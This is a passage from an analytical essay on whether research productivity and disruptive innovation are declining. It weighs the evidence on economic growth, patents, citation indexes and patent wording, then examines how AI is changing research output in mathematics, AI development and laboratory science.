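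Still, a plain headcount shows similar growth for the period that Jones examined in 1995. The number of scientists and engineers rose fivefold in 37 years, or about 4.4% a year, compared with the 4.3% a year that Bloom and colleagues find for effective researchers since the 1930s. Poor records are a greater worry for the early decades. If statisticians missed more research in the 1930s than they do now, the 23-fold rise is overstated. But to account for the whole fall in research productivity, they would have had to miss more than 95% of the research done in the 1930s.

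### Do firms still find ideas?

The more recent *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, in Asterisk, accepts that research has grown faster than output but questions whether the reason is that ideas have become harder to find. Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of new ideas from growth, so they miss good ideas that don't raise output. The article gives the example of seed companies that keep developing better seeds which farmers don't buy, perhaps because trying a new seed is risky. Yields would stagnate and research productivity would appear to fall, even though the seeds were improving.

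Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched patents to Census Bureau records of American firms from 1977 to 2021. They tested separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth.

Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Earlier studies had found that patents per researcher or per dollar were falling in the United States and other countries. Fort and colleagues find the same decline among publicly traded companies, but those companies account for a shrinking share of patents. Manufacturers, which dominated older surveys of research, had more than 70% of patents in the 1970s but 30% in the 2010s.

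Extra research also seems to have become more effective. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% tended to get about 2.5% more patents. By 2012–2016, a firm that did the same tended to get nearly 5% more.

The second step has not weakened either. At the start of the period, firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster saw their sales per worker grow 1.2 points faster. By 2012–2017 the difference was 3.7 points. If firms had merely been patenting more trivial inventions, this link should have weakened. The growth that disappeared was the part common to all patenting firms, regardless of their own patents. This common growth rose until the early 1990s and then declined steadily.

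Fort and colleagues don't establish why, but one possibility they raise is that firms now benefit less from each other's ideas. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, suggests three causes: ideas spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, the workforce is growing more slowly, and large firms use political influence to hold back competitors. Asterisk cites a 2017 study by the economist Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that the average firm's productivity was growing as fast as before but that less productive firms had gained market share.

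These results conflict with Bloom and colleagues less than the two titles suggest. Suppose a firm owns 100 patents and gains 10 in a year, so its stock grows by 10%. Once it owns 200, it needs 20 new patents a year to grow at that rate. If each patent costs the same as before, the firm has to double its research budget. Exponential growth therefore gets harder to achieve even though ideas are no harder to find. Fort and colleagues acknowledge this difference between the flow of patents and its growth rate.

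In Jones's equation, the number of new ideas per researcher is proportional to *A*^(1−β). When β is between 0 and 1, new ideas per researcher increase as technology advances, even though the growth rate per researcher falls. The rise in patents per dollar that Fort and colleagues found fits a β in that range, but not the 3.4 that Bloom and colleagues estimate for the economy, which implies that ideas per researcher should have dropped sharply. If patents are a good measure of ideas, much of the fall in research productivity must come from what happens after firms have an idea.

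That assumption is doubtful. *Patents to Products*, a study of consumer goods, finds that more than half of new products come from firms with no patents. It also finds that the link between patents and new products is weaker for larger firms, which have more reason to use patents to block competitors. Fort and colleagues' results are less uniform than their title suggests. After they account for each firm's research spending, the average number of patents granted per firm declines over time, although better measures of patent quality mostly show no such decline.

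A valuable idea can help the firm that has it more than it helps the economy. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), another Census Bureau working paper, finds that research in American manufacturing had a growing effect on the output of the firms that did it between 1976 and 2018. But it also concludes that the results of research became obsolete faster and that technological rivalry rose sharply. If a firm's new product mainly takes customers from a rival's three-year-old product, both firms may have to spend heavily on research while total output grows slowly. This could also explain Fort and colleagues' finding that patents help the firms that own them while growth across all firms weakens.

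### What the two sides agree on

Clancy finds considerable agreement about the data underlying this dispute. Across many fields and measures, with few exceptions, progress at a constant percentage rate has required more and more research. In several of the exceptions, research productivity held up in the past but has not for at least a decade.

He doesn't think this proves that ideas themselves are harder to find, because nobody has managed to count ideas directly, and the cause could be either nature or badly run institutions. It also doesn't mean that technology has stagnated, because society has at least partly made up for lower research productivity by doing much more research.

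## Are important inventions becoming rarer?

Economists infer the supply of new ideas from growth or from patents per dollar. Other researchers have tried to count or grade inventions directly, using reference books, citations and the wording of patents. Most of these studies find that important inventions have become rarer relative to the number of people, papers or patents. There is much less evidence that the total number of important inventions has fallen.

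### A peak in 1873

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Huebner took 7,198 events since 1453 from a reference book on the history of science and technology. He divided the number of events each year by world population and fitted a modified bell curve, which peaks in 1873. He reasoned that if technology had no limit, each invention would make the next one easier, so the number per person should keep rising. Because it fell instead, he concluded that people had already developed 85% of the technology that would ever be worth its cost.

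The peak depends on dividing by population. The table uses his formula and multiplies the result by population to get the total.

| Year | World population (billions) | Events per billion people | Total events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1873 | 1.4 | 16 | 23 |
| 1950 | 2.5 | 13 | 33 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 9 | 41 |
| 2004 | 6.4 | 5 | 34 |
| 2024 (forecast) | 8.1 | 3 | 23 |

Total important events per year nearly doubled in the century after 1873, the supposed peak of the rate per person. Huebner projected that by 2024 this rate would fall to the highest level reached in the Dark Ages, but even then the world would produce as many important events a year as in 1873.

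Events per person measure how inventive the average person is, but the total matters more for the pace of technology because everyone can use the same invention. Also, much of the population growth was in poor countries that employed few researchers. Huebner considered dividing by population lenient because average income grew even faster, but that doesn't address either problem.

The stock of inventions on Huebner's curve grew by about 0.7% a year from 1453 until the middle of the twentieth century, and its growth had slowed to about 0.5% a year by 2004. His data therefore show steady exponential growth followed by a slowdown, with no turning point in 1873.

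He also divided the number of patents granted to US residents by the US population. That series peaked in 1916, at under 400 per million people, and was rising again in the 1990s. By 2019 it had passed the old peak, with US residents receiving about 167,000 patents, or roughly 500 per million. The series no longer looks like a bell curve, though the rise may only mean that firms found it more worthwhile to apply.

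*Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) collected reactions for New Scientist. Kurzweil called the list arbitrary, although his own charts of shrinking gaps also relied on lists of milestones. The futurist John Smart argued that innovation increasingly happens inside computers, where people don't notice it. Huebner replied that anything the chroniclers of technology miss is probably minor. This dismisses recent inventions too quickly, since they may need decades to prove their worth. But the book could also overcount recent events, as it lists 37 space shuttle missions separately.

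### Smil's case for the 1880s

Smil (2020), in *Numbers Don't Lie*, suggests that the 1880s may have been the most inventive decade in history. Engineers built the first commercial power stations and petrol cars, and Heinrich Hertz showed that radio waves exist. Smil considers most recent advances to be variations on two older discoveries, the microprocessor and the use of radio waves. A society can be rich without microchips, as some were in the 1960s, but microchips need electricity to work.

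He also describes a woman's ordinary day in America. She rides a light railway descended from the electric streetcar, enters a steel-framed skyscraper through a revolving door, takes an electric lift and writes with a ballpoint pen. He traces all of these to the 1880s.

Judging inventions by how much later technology depends on them favours old ones, because later inventions nearly always build on earlier ones. The comparison also depends heavily on whether an invention is dated by its patent or by its first commercial success. John Loud patented a ballpoint pen in 1888, but nobody sold a successful one for writing on paper until around the Second World War. Smil makes a good case that the 1880s were exceptional, but not that invention has declined ever since.

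### How the disruptiveness index works

Researchers can use citations to grade millions of works without a historian's judgement. The disruptiveness index, or CD index, is based on the idea that when a work replaces its predecessors, later authors stop citing them.

Suppose a new paper cites two older ones. Over the next five years, six papers cite only the new paper (*F*), two cite both it and at least one of the older papers (*B*), and two cite only the older papers (*R*). The index is

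CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*) = (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4

It runs from −1, when everyone who cites the new paper also cites its predecessors, to 1, when nobody cites the predecessors at all.

| Case | *F* | *B* | *R* | CD index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Later authors cite only the new paper | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Later authors always cite an older paper too | 0 | 8 | 0 | −1 |
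| As in the example, but one older paper is famous | 6 | 2 | 92 | 0.04 |
| As in the example, but the database lacks the new paper's references | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last two rows, the new paper is no more or less original than in the example. Both cases turn out to matter.

The index also doesn't measure importance. Two papers that led to Nobel prizes have very different scores. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which gave chemists a practical way to calculate the behaviour of electrons, scores −0.22 because it built on existing theorems.

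### How much did disruptiveness fall?

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) calculated the index for 25 million papers from 1945–2010 and 3.9 million US patents from 1976–2010. The average fell in every broad field. The table shows the fields with the smallest and largest percentage declines.

| | Period | Average at start | Average at end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
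| Social science papers | 1945–2010 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Physical science papers | 1945–2010 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Computer and communications patents | 1980–2010 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Drug and medical patents | 1980–2010 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

Most of the fall came early, and the patent averages began to level off between 2000 and 2005. Titles also used fewer different words relative to their total length, and verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to "improve" and "enhance". The drop in word variety is weak evidence, because the ratio of different words to total words tends to fall as the amount of text grows.

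The number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant. Their share fell because the number of less disruptive ones grew greatly, and more publications do not necessarily mean more progress.

An earlier draft, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), reports that scientists and inventors increasingly cite a narrower range of work, older work and their own work, and that all three habits are associated with lower disruptiveness. Park and colleagues suggest that disruptiveness may be declining because researchers write too much and read too little. They doubt that the easy discoveries have run out, since different fields would be unlikely to exhaust them at the same time. But if databases or citation habits had changed across all fields, we would also expect a similar decline everywhere.

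### The missing references

If a database records no references for a paper, the paper gets a disruptiveness score of exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues found about 972,000 papers and 142,000 patents with that score in the data of Park and colleagues. A bug in the plotting software had hidden them from the published charts of scores.

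Holst and colleagues checked the originals of 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. Such entries became less common over time. When Holst and colleagues removed works with a score of 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

The few works with a score of 1 have a large effect on the average score. They were 4.3% of papers, so they contributed about 0.043 to an average of only about 0.040. The other papers therefore average roughly zero. Among patents, works with a score of 1 contributed about 0.049 of the 0.123 average.

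Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline remains after the critics' own corrections are applied. They also found serious faults in SciSciNet, the free database that Holst and colleagues used for much of their work on papers. A fifth of the entries they could match weren't research, and the sample included 26 Dr. Seuss books. Web of Science, the commercial database used in the original study, contained 48 of the 100 papers the critics had checked and had the references for 45 of those.

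These are good objections to SciSciNet, but the 972,000 papers came from Web of Science. When Park and colleagues applied the critics' statistical model to their original data, scores still fell by 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents. They stress that 0.082 is about the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. But before these adjustments, scores had fallen by 0.36 in physical science and 0.48 in social science, so only about a fifth of the decline in papers remains. About half of the decline in patents remains. The index also has a weakness, because Nobel-winning papers score only 0.09 above average on a scale from −1 to 1.

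Nature published both sides of the debate on 12 August 2026, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*. By then the critics had softened their title to say that faulty data "can partially drive" the decline, which is closer to what the numbers support (title from Vrije Universiteit Brussel, 2026).

The patent data have a similar fault. The original study didn't count references to patents from before 1976, so many patents from around 1980 seemed to have few predecessors. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) challenged the reported decline. The version published in 2024 added the older references and found a smaller decline.

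### Longer reference lists

Changing citation habits can lower the index even when the database is perfect. A paper with a longer reference list is more likely to cite a famous work that hundreds of later authors cite for other reasons. Those later citations raise *R* and push the score towards zero, as in the fourth row of the toy example.

*The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2023) simulated a scientific literature in which reference lists grew. The simulation reproduced the size and speed of the observed decline, and capping the length of the lists reversed the trend. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen et al., 2024) reanalysed real papers from 1995–2015 and found hardly any trend after adjustment, but most of the decline had happened before 1995.

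Park and colleagues answered by leaving *R* out of the formula. Scores still fell, but they stayed flat when a computer shuffled the citations at random. This addresses the problem of famous references, though perhaps not that of longer reference lists in general. An author who cites 50 works instead of 10 is more likely to cite both a paper and one of its predecessors, which raises *B*. This effect would hardly appear under random shuffling, because shuffling breaks up the clusters of related papers that authors tend to cite together.

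Others doubt that the index measures anything useful. According to the blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors conclude that high scores in social science usually reflect relabelled ideas, missing citations or subfields that ignore each other. If so, the steep fall in social science scores may be partly good news. Larrègue and Gingras reject the index altogether in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026).

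### A hundred and five studies

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, the large majority of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote it, so it isn't a neutral source.

The 105 studies are also far from independent. Twenty use the same database, Microsoft Academic Graph, and many calculate the same index. Others offer only indirect evidence, such as findings that the workforce is ageing and that older researchers are less disruptive. The inventory includes research on novelty and breakthroughs only if it also examines disruption, so it omits some of the most relevant alternatives.

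Studies that avoid citations are more informative. Some find declines when they examine the wording of patents, the features of new cars or Japanese woodblock prints. But James Bessen and colleagues found that leading American firms lost their position to rivals increasingly often from 1970 until the late 1990s, and less often only after about 2000. That timing fits poorly with the decline found in papers, which was steepest soon after 1945.

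The exceptions are mostly in young or fast-changing fields. Disruptiveness rose in fetal surgery, and in AI research after 2014, when deep learning became dominant. Highly disruptive patents became more common after 2008, especially in information technology. AI patents, by contrast, became less disruptive over the past two decades. These differences suggest that the decline isn't entirely a data error, since an error that affected every field equally wouldn't produce them.

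### Breakthroughs in the wording of patents

Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy took a different approach in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021). They compared the text of US patents since 1840 and looked for ones that differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones:

importance = similarity to later patents / similarity to earlier patents

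A patent scores highly if it introduces terms that other inventors then adopt, but not if it is merely unusual. Kelly and colleagues treat the top 10% as breakthroughs.

Breakthroughs per person come in waves. Electricity and transport led in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications after 1980. The first wave supports Smil, but the last one contradicts a steady decline since the 1880s. Researcher Tamay Besiroglu's list of key patents, reposted in *technological innovation over long haul* (2021), also shows different fields leading at different times. Chemistry supplied about half of the innovations in the 1930s, and genetics surged after 1980.

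Different measures can show different trends for the same patents. In Alex Yang's study of more than six million US patents from 1980 to 2017, the citation index fell steadily, while a text-based measure of breakthroughs rose and fell with the economy.

Another text-based measure has fallen, though. Donald Bowen and colleagues measured how quickly the vocabulary in each patent was spreading, and found that the average in 2010 was about a quarter of its peak around 1950. Bowen's team looked at the average patent, whereas Kelly and colleagues counted the best ones. Kelly and colleagues also subtract each year's average score to correct for changes in language and scanning errors over time, so their method can't detect a decline that affects all patents equally.

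### What survives a change of measure?

The evidence is strongest for the decline in the average patent, which appears in both citations and text and remains after corrections for missing references. The decline in the average paper is less certain because most of it disappears after those corrections. The fall in inventions per person that Huebner reported is consistent with the fall in research productivity, but its size depends on who counts as a potential inventor.

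There is no comparable evidence that the total number of breakthroughs has fallen. Huebner's yearly total was higher in 2004 than in 1873, the number of highly disruptive works has stayed roughly constant, and the wording of patents shows a major wave of breakthroughs after 1980. The result for disruptive works is the least reliable of the three, because works with missing references also count as highly disruptive.

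A constant number of breakthroughs a year would be a slowdown by the strict definition, but progress could still be steady or faster if recent breakthroughs were more valuable than older ones. Citations and wording can't show whether they were, because they record how later authors wrote rather than how much an invention changed people's lives.

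## Is AI making research more productive?

Citations and patents take years to show which inventions mattered, so they can't yet measure the value of research done with generative AI. But people can already count solved problems in mathematics, AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own research, and scientists have answered surveys about what has changed in their laboratories.

### Faster progress at a higher price

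Research productivity is the growth rate divided by research effort, measured as the effective number of researchers, so it rises only if the growth rate increases by a larger percentage than research effort does. In Bloom and colleagues' method, spending on AI counts as research effort, just as spending on salaries does.

Suppose a company spends $20 million a year on research and improves its product by 5% a year. It then spends another $10 million a year on AI, and the improvement rises to 6%. Progress is 20% faster, but spending is 50% higher, so research productivity, measured as improvement per dollar, has fallen by 20%. If the same AI had cost $1 million a year, research productivity would have risen by 14%.

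The price of a given level of AI performance is falling quickly, but researchers are using far more AI. At OpenAI, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August 2026 and $2,400 a day by October. Over 250 working days, the October rate comes to $600,000 a year per researcher. If a skilled graduate costs $100,000 a year, that would pay for six more researchers. These figures use list prices, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

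AI research has long depended on fast-growing inputs. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that spending on AI hardware grew about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, while computing per dollar grew 1.5-fold a year. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, meaning they needed about a third as much computing to reach the same performance. That rate is extremely fast, but it stayed roughly constant while spending multiplied. If all the hardware counts as research effort, research productivity in AI fell by about 60% a year, far faster than in computer chips. The true fall must be smaller, because companies also use the hardware to serve customers.

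Some of the gain in efficiency also came from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the computing needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and newer methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

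Mathematics shows the clearest break with the past. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* tracked conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that about half were still open a century after they were proposed. At that pre-AI rate, mathematicians would solve about one problem from a list of 100 open problems every year and a half.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months before December 2026. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four, and at least 68 times the average rate for those 34 years. The solved problems include the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was arguably the most famous of them. Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved it in November with the company's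 Claude models.

The author, who writes under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, ranked problems by how often papers mention them. This avoids relying on one person's view of importance, but it measures fame. AI companies have deliberately targeted famous problems, so the list probably shows a larger jump than a random sample of mathematical questions would.

djbinder found no support for the idea that AI succeeds mainly by searching for counterexamples, which can settle a question without explaining much. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results that people obtained over the past decade.

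A release by OpenAI in October gives a better idea of how many attempts each result takes, because the number of failures is known. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. OpenAI listed 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Within days it had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14. The release covered 90 of the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a list that language models rank by importance, with fame as only one of several criteria.

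Leech and colleagues estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failed attempts cost the same, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000, so leaving out the failures would make AI look about 17 times cheaper. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in the summer, at less than $2,000 each, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many others it had tried.

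These averages exclude the strongest result in the October release, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and probably cost much more. But even $17,000 is only a few months' pay for a mathematician, and mathematicians had failed for decades to solve many of these problems. Research productivity in solving known problems has therefore risen enormously, unless we count a large share of the models' development cost as spending on mathematics, even though companies built them mostly for other purposes.

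### Will the good problems run out?

AI can't keep solving problems on a fixed list at this rate for long. If it solved 32 every six months, it would finish the remaining 68 in just over a year. If it instead solved 32% of the remaining problems every six months, it would solve 22 in the next half-year and 15 in the one after that.

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues that good mathematical problems could become scarce, even though people can always pose new ones. He compares this to a shortage of drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean. Anyone can ask for a distant digit of pi, for example, but the answer would teach nobody anything. Good problems lead to new insights, and Tao thinks people are now using them up faster than they can be replaced. If he is right, AI has made ideas in mathematics much easier to find, but they will also become harder to find again sooner.

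Solving a problem also doesn't immediately improve technology. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects that some would eventually have practical value if people understood the new ideas in them. Understanding them takes time, so the results may have little effect on technology for years, even though the proofs arrived quickly.

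### A proof that improvement has to stop

Some research shows that no further progress is possible. Computers multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers, for graphics, AI and many other tasks. The usual method takes about *n*³ arithmetic operations to multiply two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns. Over several decades, researchers lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2.

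In October 2026 OpenAI published a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. In November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices takes a trillion operations with an exponent of 3, about 3 billion with 2.37 and 1 billion with 2.25.

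The final step in lowering the exponent took months instead of decades, but the exponent can't go any lower, however many researchers or AI systems work on it. They can still reduce the constant factors, which often matter more in practice, or build faster chips.

This limit has been proved mathematically, whereas Huebner and Modis could only infer limits to technology by fitting curves to past inventions. Most technologies have no such proof, but in any field that has a limit, faster research reaches it sooner, so a burst of progress from AI could bring an earlier slowdown.

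### How much AI research can AI do?

AI companies have a strong incentive to automate their own research. OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often AI agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. In October, agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

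The success rate covers only individual tasks that researchers chose to delegate to agents. It understates how much agents have improved if researchers delegate harder tasks as agents get better, and it overstates how much of the whole job agents can do if researchers keep the hardest tasks for themselves.

Even perfect automation of 46% of the work would have a limited effect on its own. If research consisted entirely of such tasks and the agents' share took no human time, the same people could do 1 / 0.54, or about 1.85 times, as much work. The actual gain would be smaller because people also have to check the agents' work and deal with the failures.

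In its September report, also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI gives other signs of faster work. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since records began in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing resources had also grown significantly, so the extra experiments weren't all due to AI. High-level planning was only a tiny part of agents' work. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate become bottlenecks.

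Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its results. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

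A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October report unless AI's help was offsetting something else, such as improvements becoming harder to find. In that case, progress might have slowed without AI, and the index could have stayed steady even though AI was contributing.

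### Two speed-ups or one that arrived twice?

Public tests show that AI has been improving faster. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose by almost twice as many points a year after April 2024 as in the two years before. The index has no natural zero, so these gains can't be expressed as a percentage growth rate. Other tests also showed acceleration, but one of the four measures Epoch AI compared did not.

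The change in 2024 coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Companies train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. AI agents can't have caused the change because they were not yet good enough to help much with research.

A more recent speed-up at Anthropic might be the first large effect of AI on AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's research in a report of 5 November 2026. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) interprets the report as showing that extra AI labour had already roughly doubled the speed of research.

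The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's models may have sped up for another reason, because the company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. The rate of improvement roughly doubled once at each company, in 2024 at OpenAI and in late 2025 at Anthropic. If AI labour were the main cause, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up a second time, but the index does not show this.

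### What the fall in pretraining loss measures

OpenAI seems to have sped up on a different measure. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Perplexity measures how uncertain those predictions are. A perplexity of 3 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely options. The pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower loss means better predictions.

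*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives this figure for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, tested on company code that was kept out of the training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis of 13 of these models, found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity rose from 2% to 14%. This is acceleration in the strict sense, although one would expect progress to slow, given the usual relationship between computing and loss.

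The data don't show that AI caused the sudden fall. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. So much of the fall might be explained by delayed human research, followed by training runs that finally used the computing power the company had accumulated.

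We can roughly allow for the delay by averaging over the whole period. The loss fell by 0.04 in the two years before February and by about 0.12 in the nine months after, which averages about 0.06 a year. That is still between two and three times the earlier rate, but far less than seven times.

Pretraining is also only part of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, had similar losses. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure, as Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) also points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

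The reverse seems to have happened in 2026, when loss broke its trend but the capability indexes did not. METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model could become much better at predicting each piece of text without improving as much at long tasks. The indexes may have problems too, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

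### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Outside mathematics and computing, researchers usually have to wait for physical processes. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, conducted for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day.

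If scientists spent the seven hours saved in a 40-hour week on more of the same work, they could do about 21% more. But 41% of them said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while only about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that AI makes some stages of research easier and moves the bottleneck to later ones, such as testing and checking.

A hypothetical laboratory illustrates the problem. AI doubles the number of hypotheses its scientists think of, but helps only a little with experiments.

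| Per month | Before AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New hypotheses | 10 | 20 |
| Hypotheses tested | 8 | 9 |
| Added to the backlog | 2 | 11 |

The laboratory has twice as many hypotheses but tests only 12.5% more, because it can test no more than nine a month experimentally, however many hypotheses it has.

A growing backlog of untested hypotheses isn't necessarily a bad sign, though. If AI also helps scientists choose which to test, they can test the nine most promising of 20 instead of eight of ten, and more of the tests may succeed. The survey doesn't measure whether this happens, and the hours saved and the size of the backlog don't show how many discoveries scientists make.

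OpenAI published case studies of GPT-5 helping scientists, but described them as curated illustrations that did not cover the full range of failures. The case studies show that AI can help with some discoveries, but not how often it does.

### More papers on fewer topics

Scientists who use AI publish more. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a study of 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. In that study, using language models was associated with a 24% to 89% rise in output, depending on the field and the author's background. The gains were largest in the social sciences and humanities and among non-native English speakers.

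Hao and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% reduction in the range of topics studied and 22% less engagement between scientists. AI-assisted research tends to move to areas that already have plenty of data.

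The threefold difference in papers can't all be the effect of AI. Scientists who are already productive and have large budgets may be more likely to adopt it. The narrowing of topics is a smaller effect, but it matters more in the long run if new fields usually begin where there is little data.

The number of papers has also become a worse measure of research. The first study found that manuscripts written with language models used more complex language but had weaker content, whereas complex writing had previously been a sign of quality. An audit of medical papers found one invented reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023. A *PLOS Biology* essay quoted in Turner's *What Counts as Impact?* (2026) argues that it is now easy to produce a plausible paper without doing any research.

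Over the past century, the number of publications has grown by orders of magnitude, while measures of disruption and breakthroughs have levelled off. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call this a "production-progress gap", as Castellacci and colleagues explain. If progress is limited by something other than writing papers, AI that speeds up writing will widen the gap. It could even slow progress if reviewers and readers need more time to find the good work.

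Their argument is strongest where a paper is easy to produce and its claims are hard to check. It applies less well to mathematics, because computers can check many of the new proofs, and a correct proof is a real result even if nobody understands it yet.

Castellacci and colleagues say that novelty and disruption have not risen along with AI-assisted publication, but they cite Park and colleagues, whose data end in 2010, too early to show what generative AI has done to novelty. Much of the apparent fall in the disruptiveness of papers also came from missing references, and the total number of breakthroughs may not have fallen. The narrower range of topics is better evidence because it comes from research that used AI.

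### Where the decline has reversed

Mathematics is the only field where the decline in research productivity has clearly reversed, and only for solving known problems. The number solved rose at least 68-fold, and computing costs per solution are low. No one has shown a similar rise in the rate at which mathematicians find good new questions.

AI progress has sped up by several measures, but research productivity rises only if the pace of progress grows faster than spending on research. Suppose the pace doubled between 2022–24 and 2024–26, roughly as Epoch AI's index suggests, while hardware spending kept growing 2.5-fold a year. Spending would have grown about sixfold between those periods, so research productivity would have fallen to about a third. This estimate is crude because companies also use the hardware to serve customers. For a better one, outsiders would need to know how much computing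 power and money each company devotes to research and how fast its models improve.

Nobody has yet measured AI's effect on the productivity of laboratory science. The data series that Bloom and colleagues compiled for chips, crops and medicine all end by 2015. If they were updated, the effects of AI would appear in them at very different times. New chip designs can reach the market within a few years, but farm research takes so long to raise crop yields that the full benefit of today's AI could not appear there until the 2040s.

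## Could automated research make growth accelerate again?

AI could restore the old feedback loop in which better technology led to more people improving it, because a company can add AI researchers by buying chips, whereas human researchers take twenty years to grow up.

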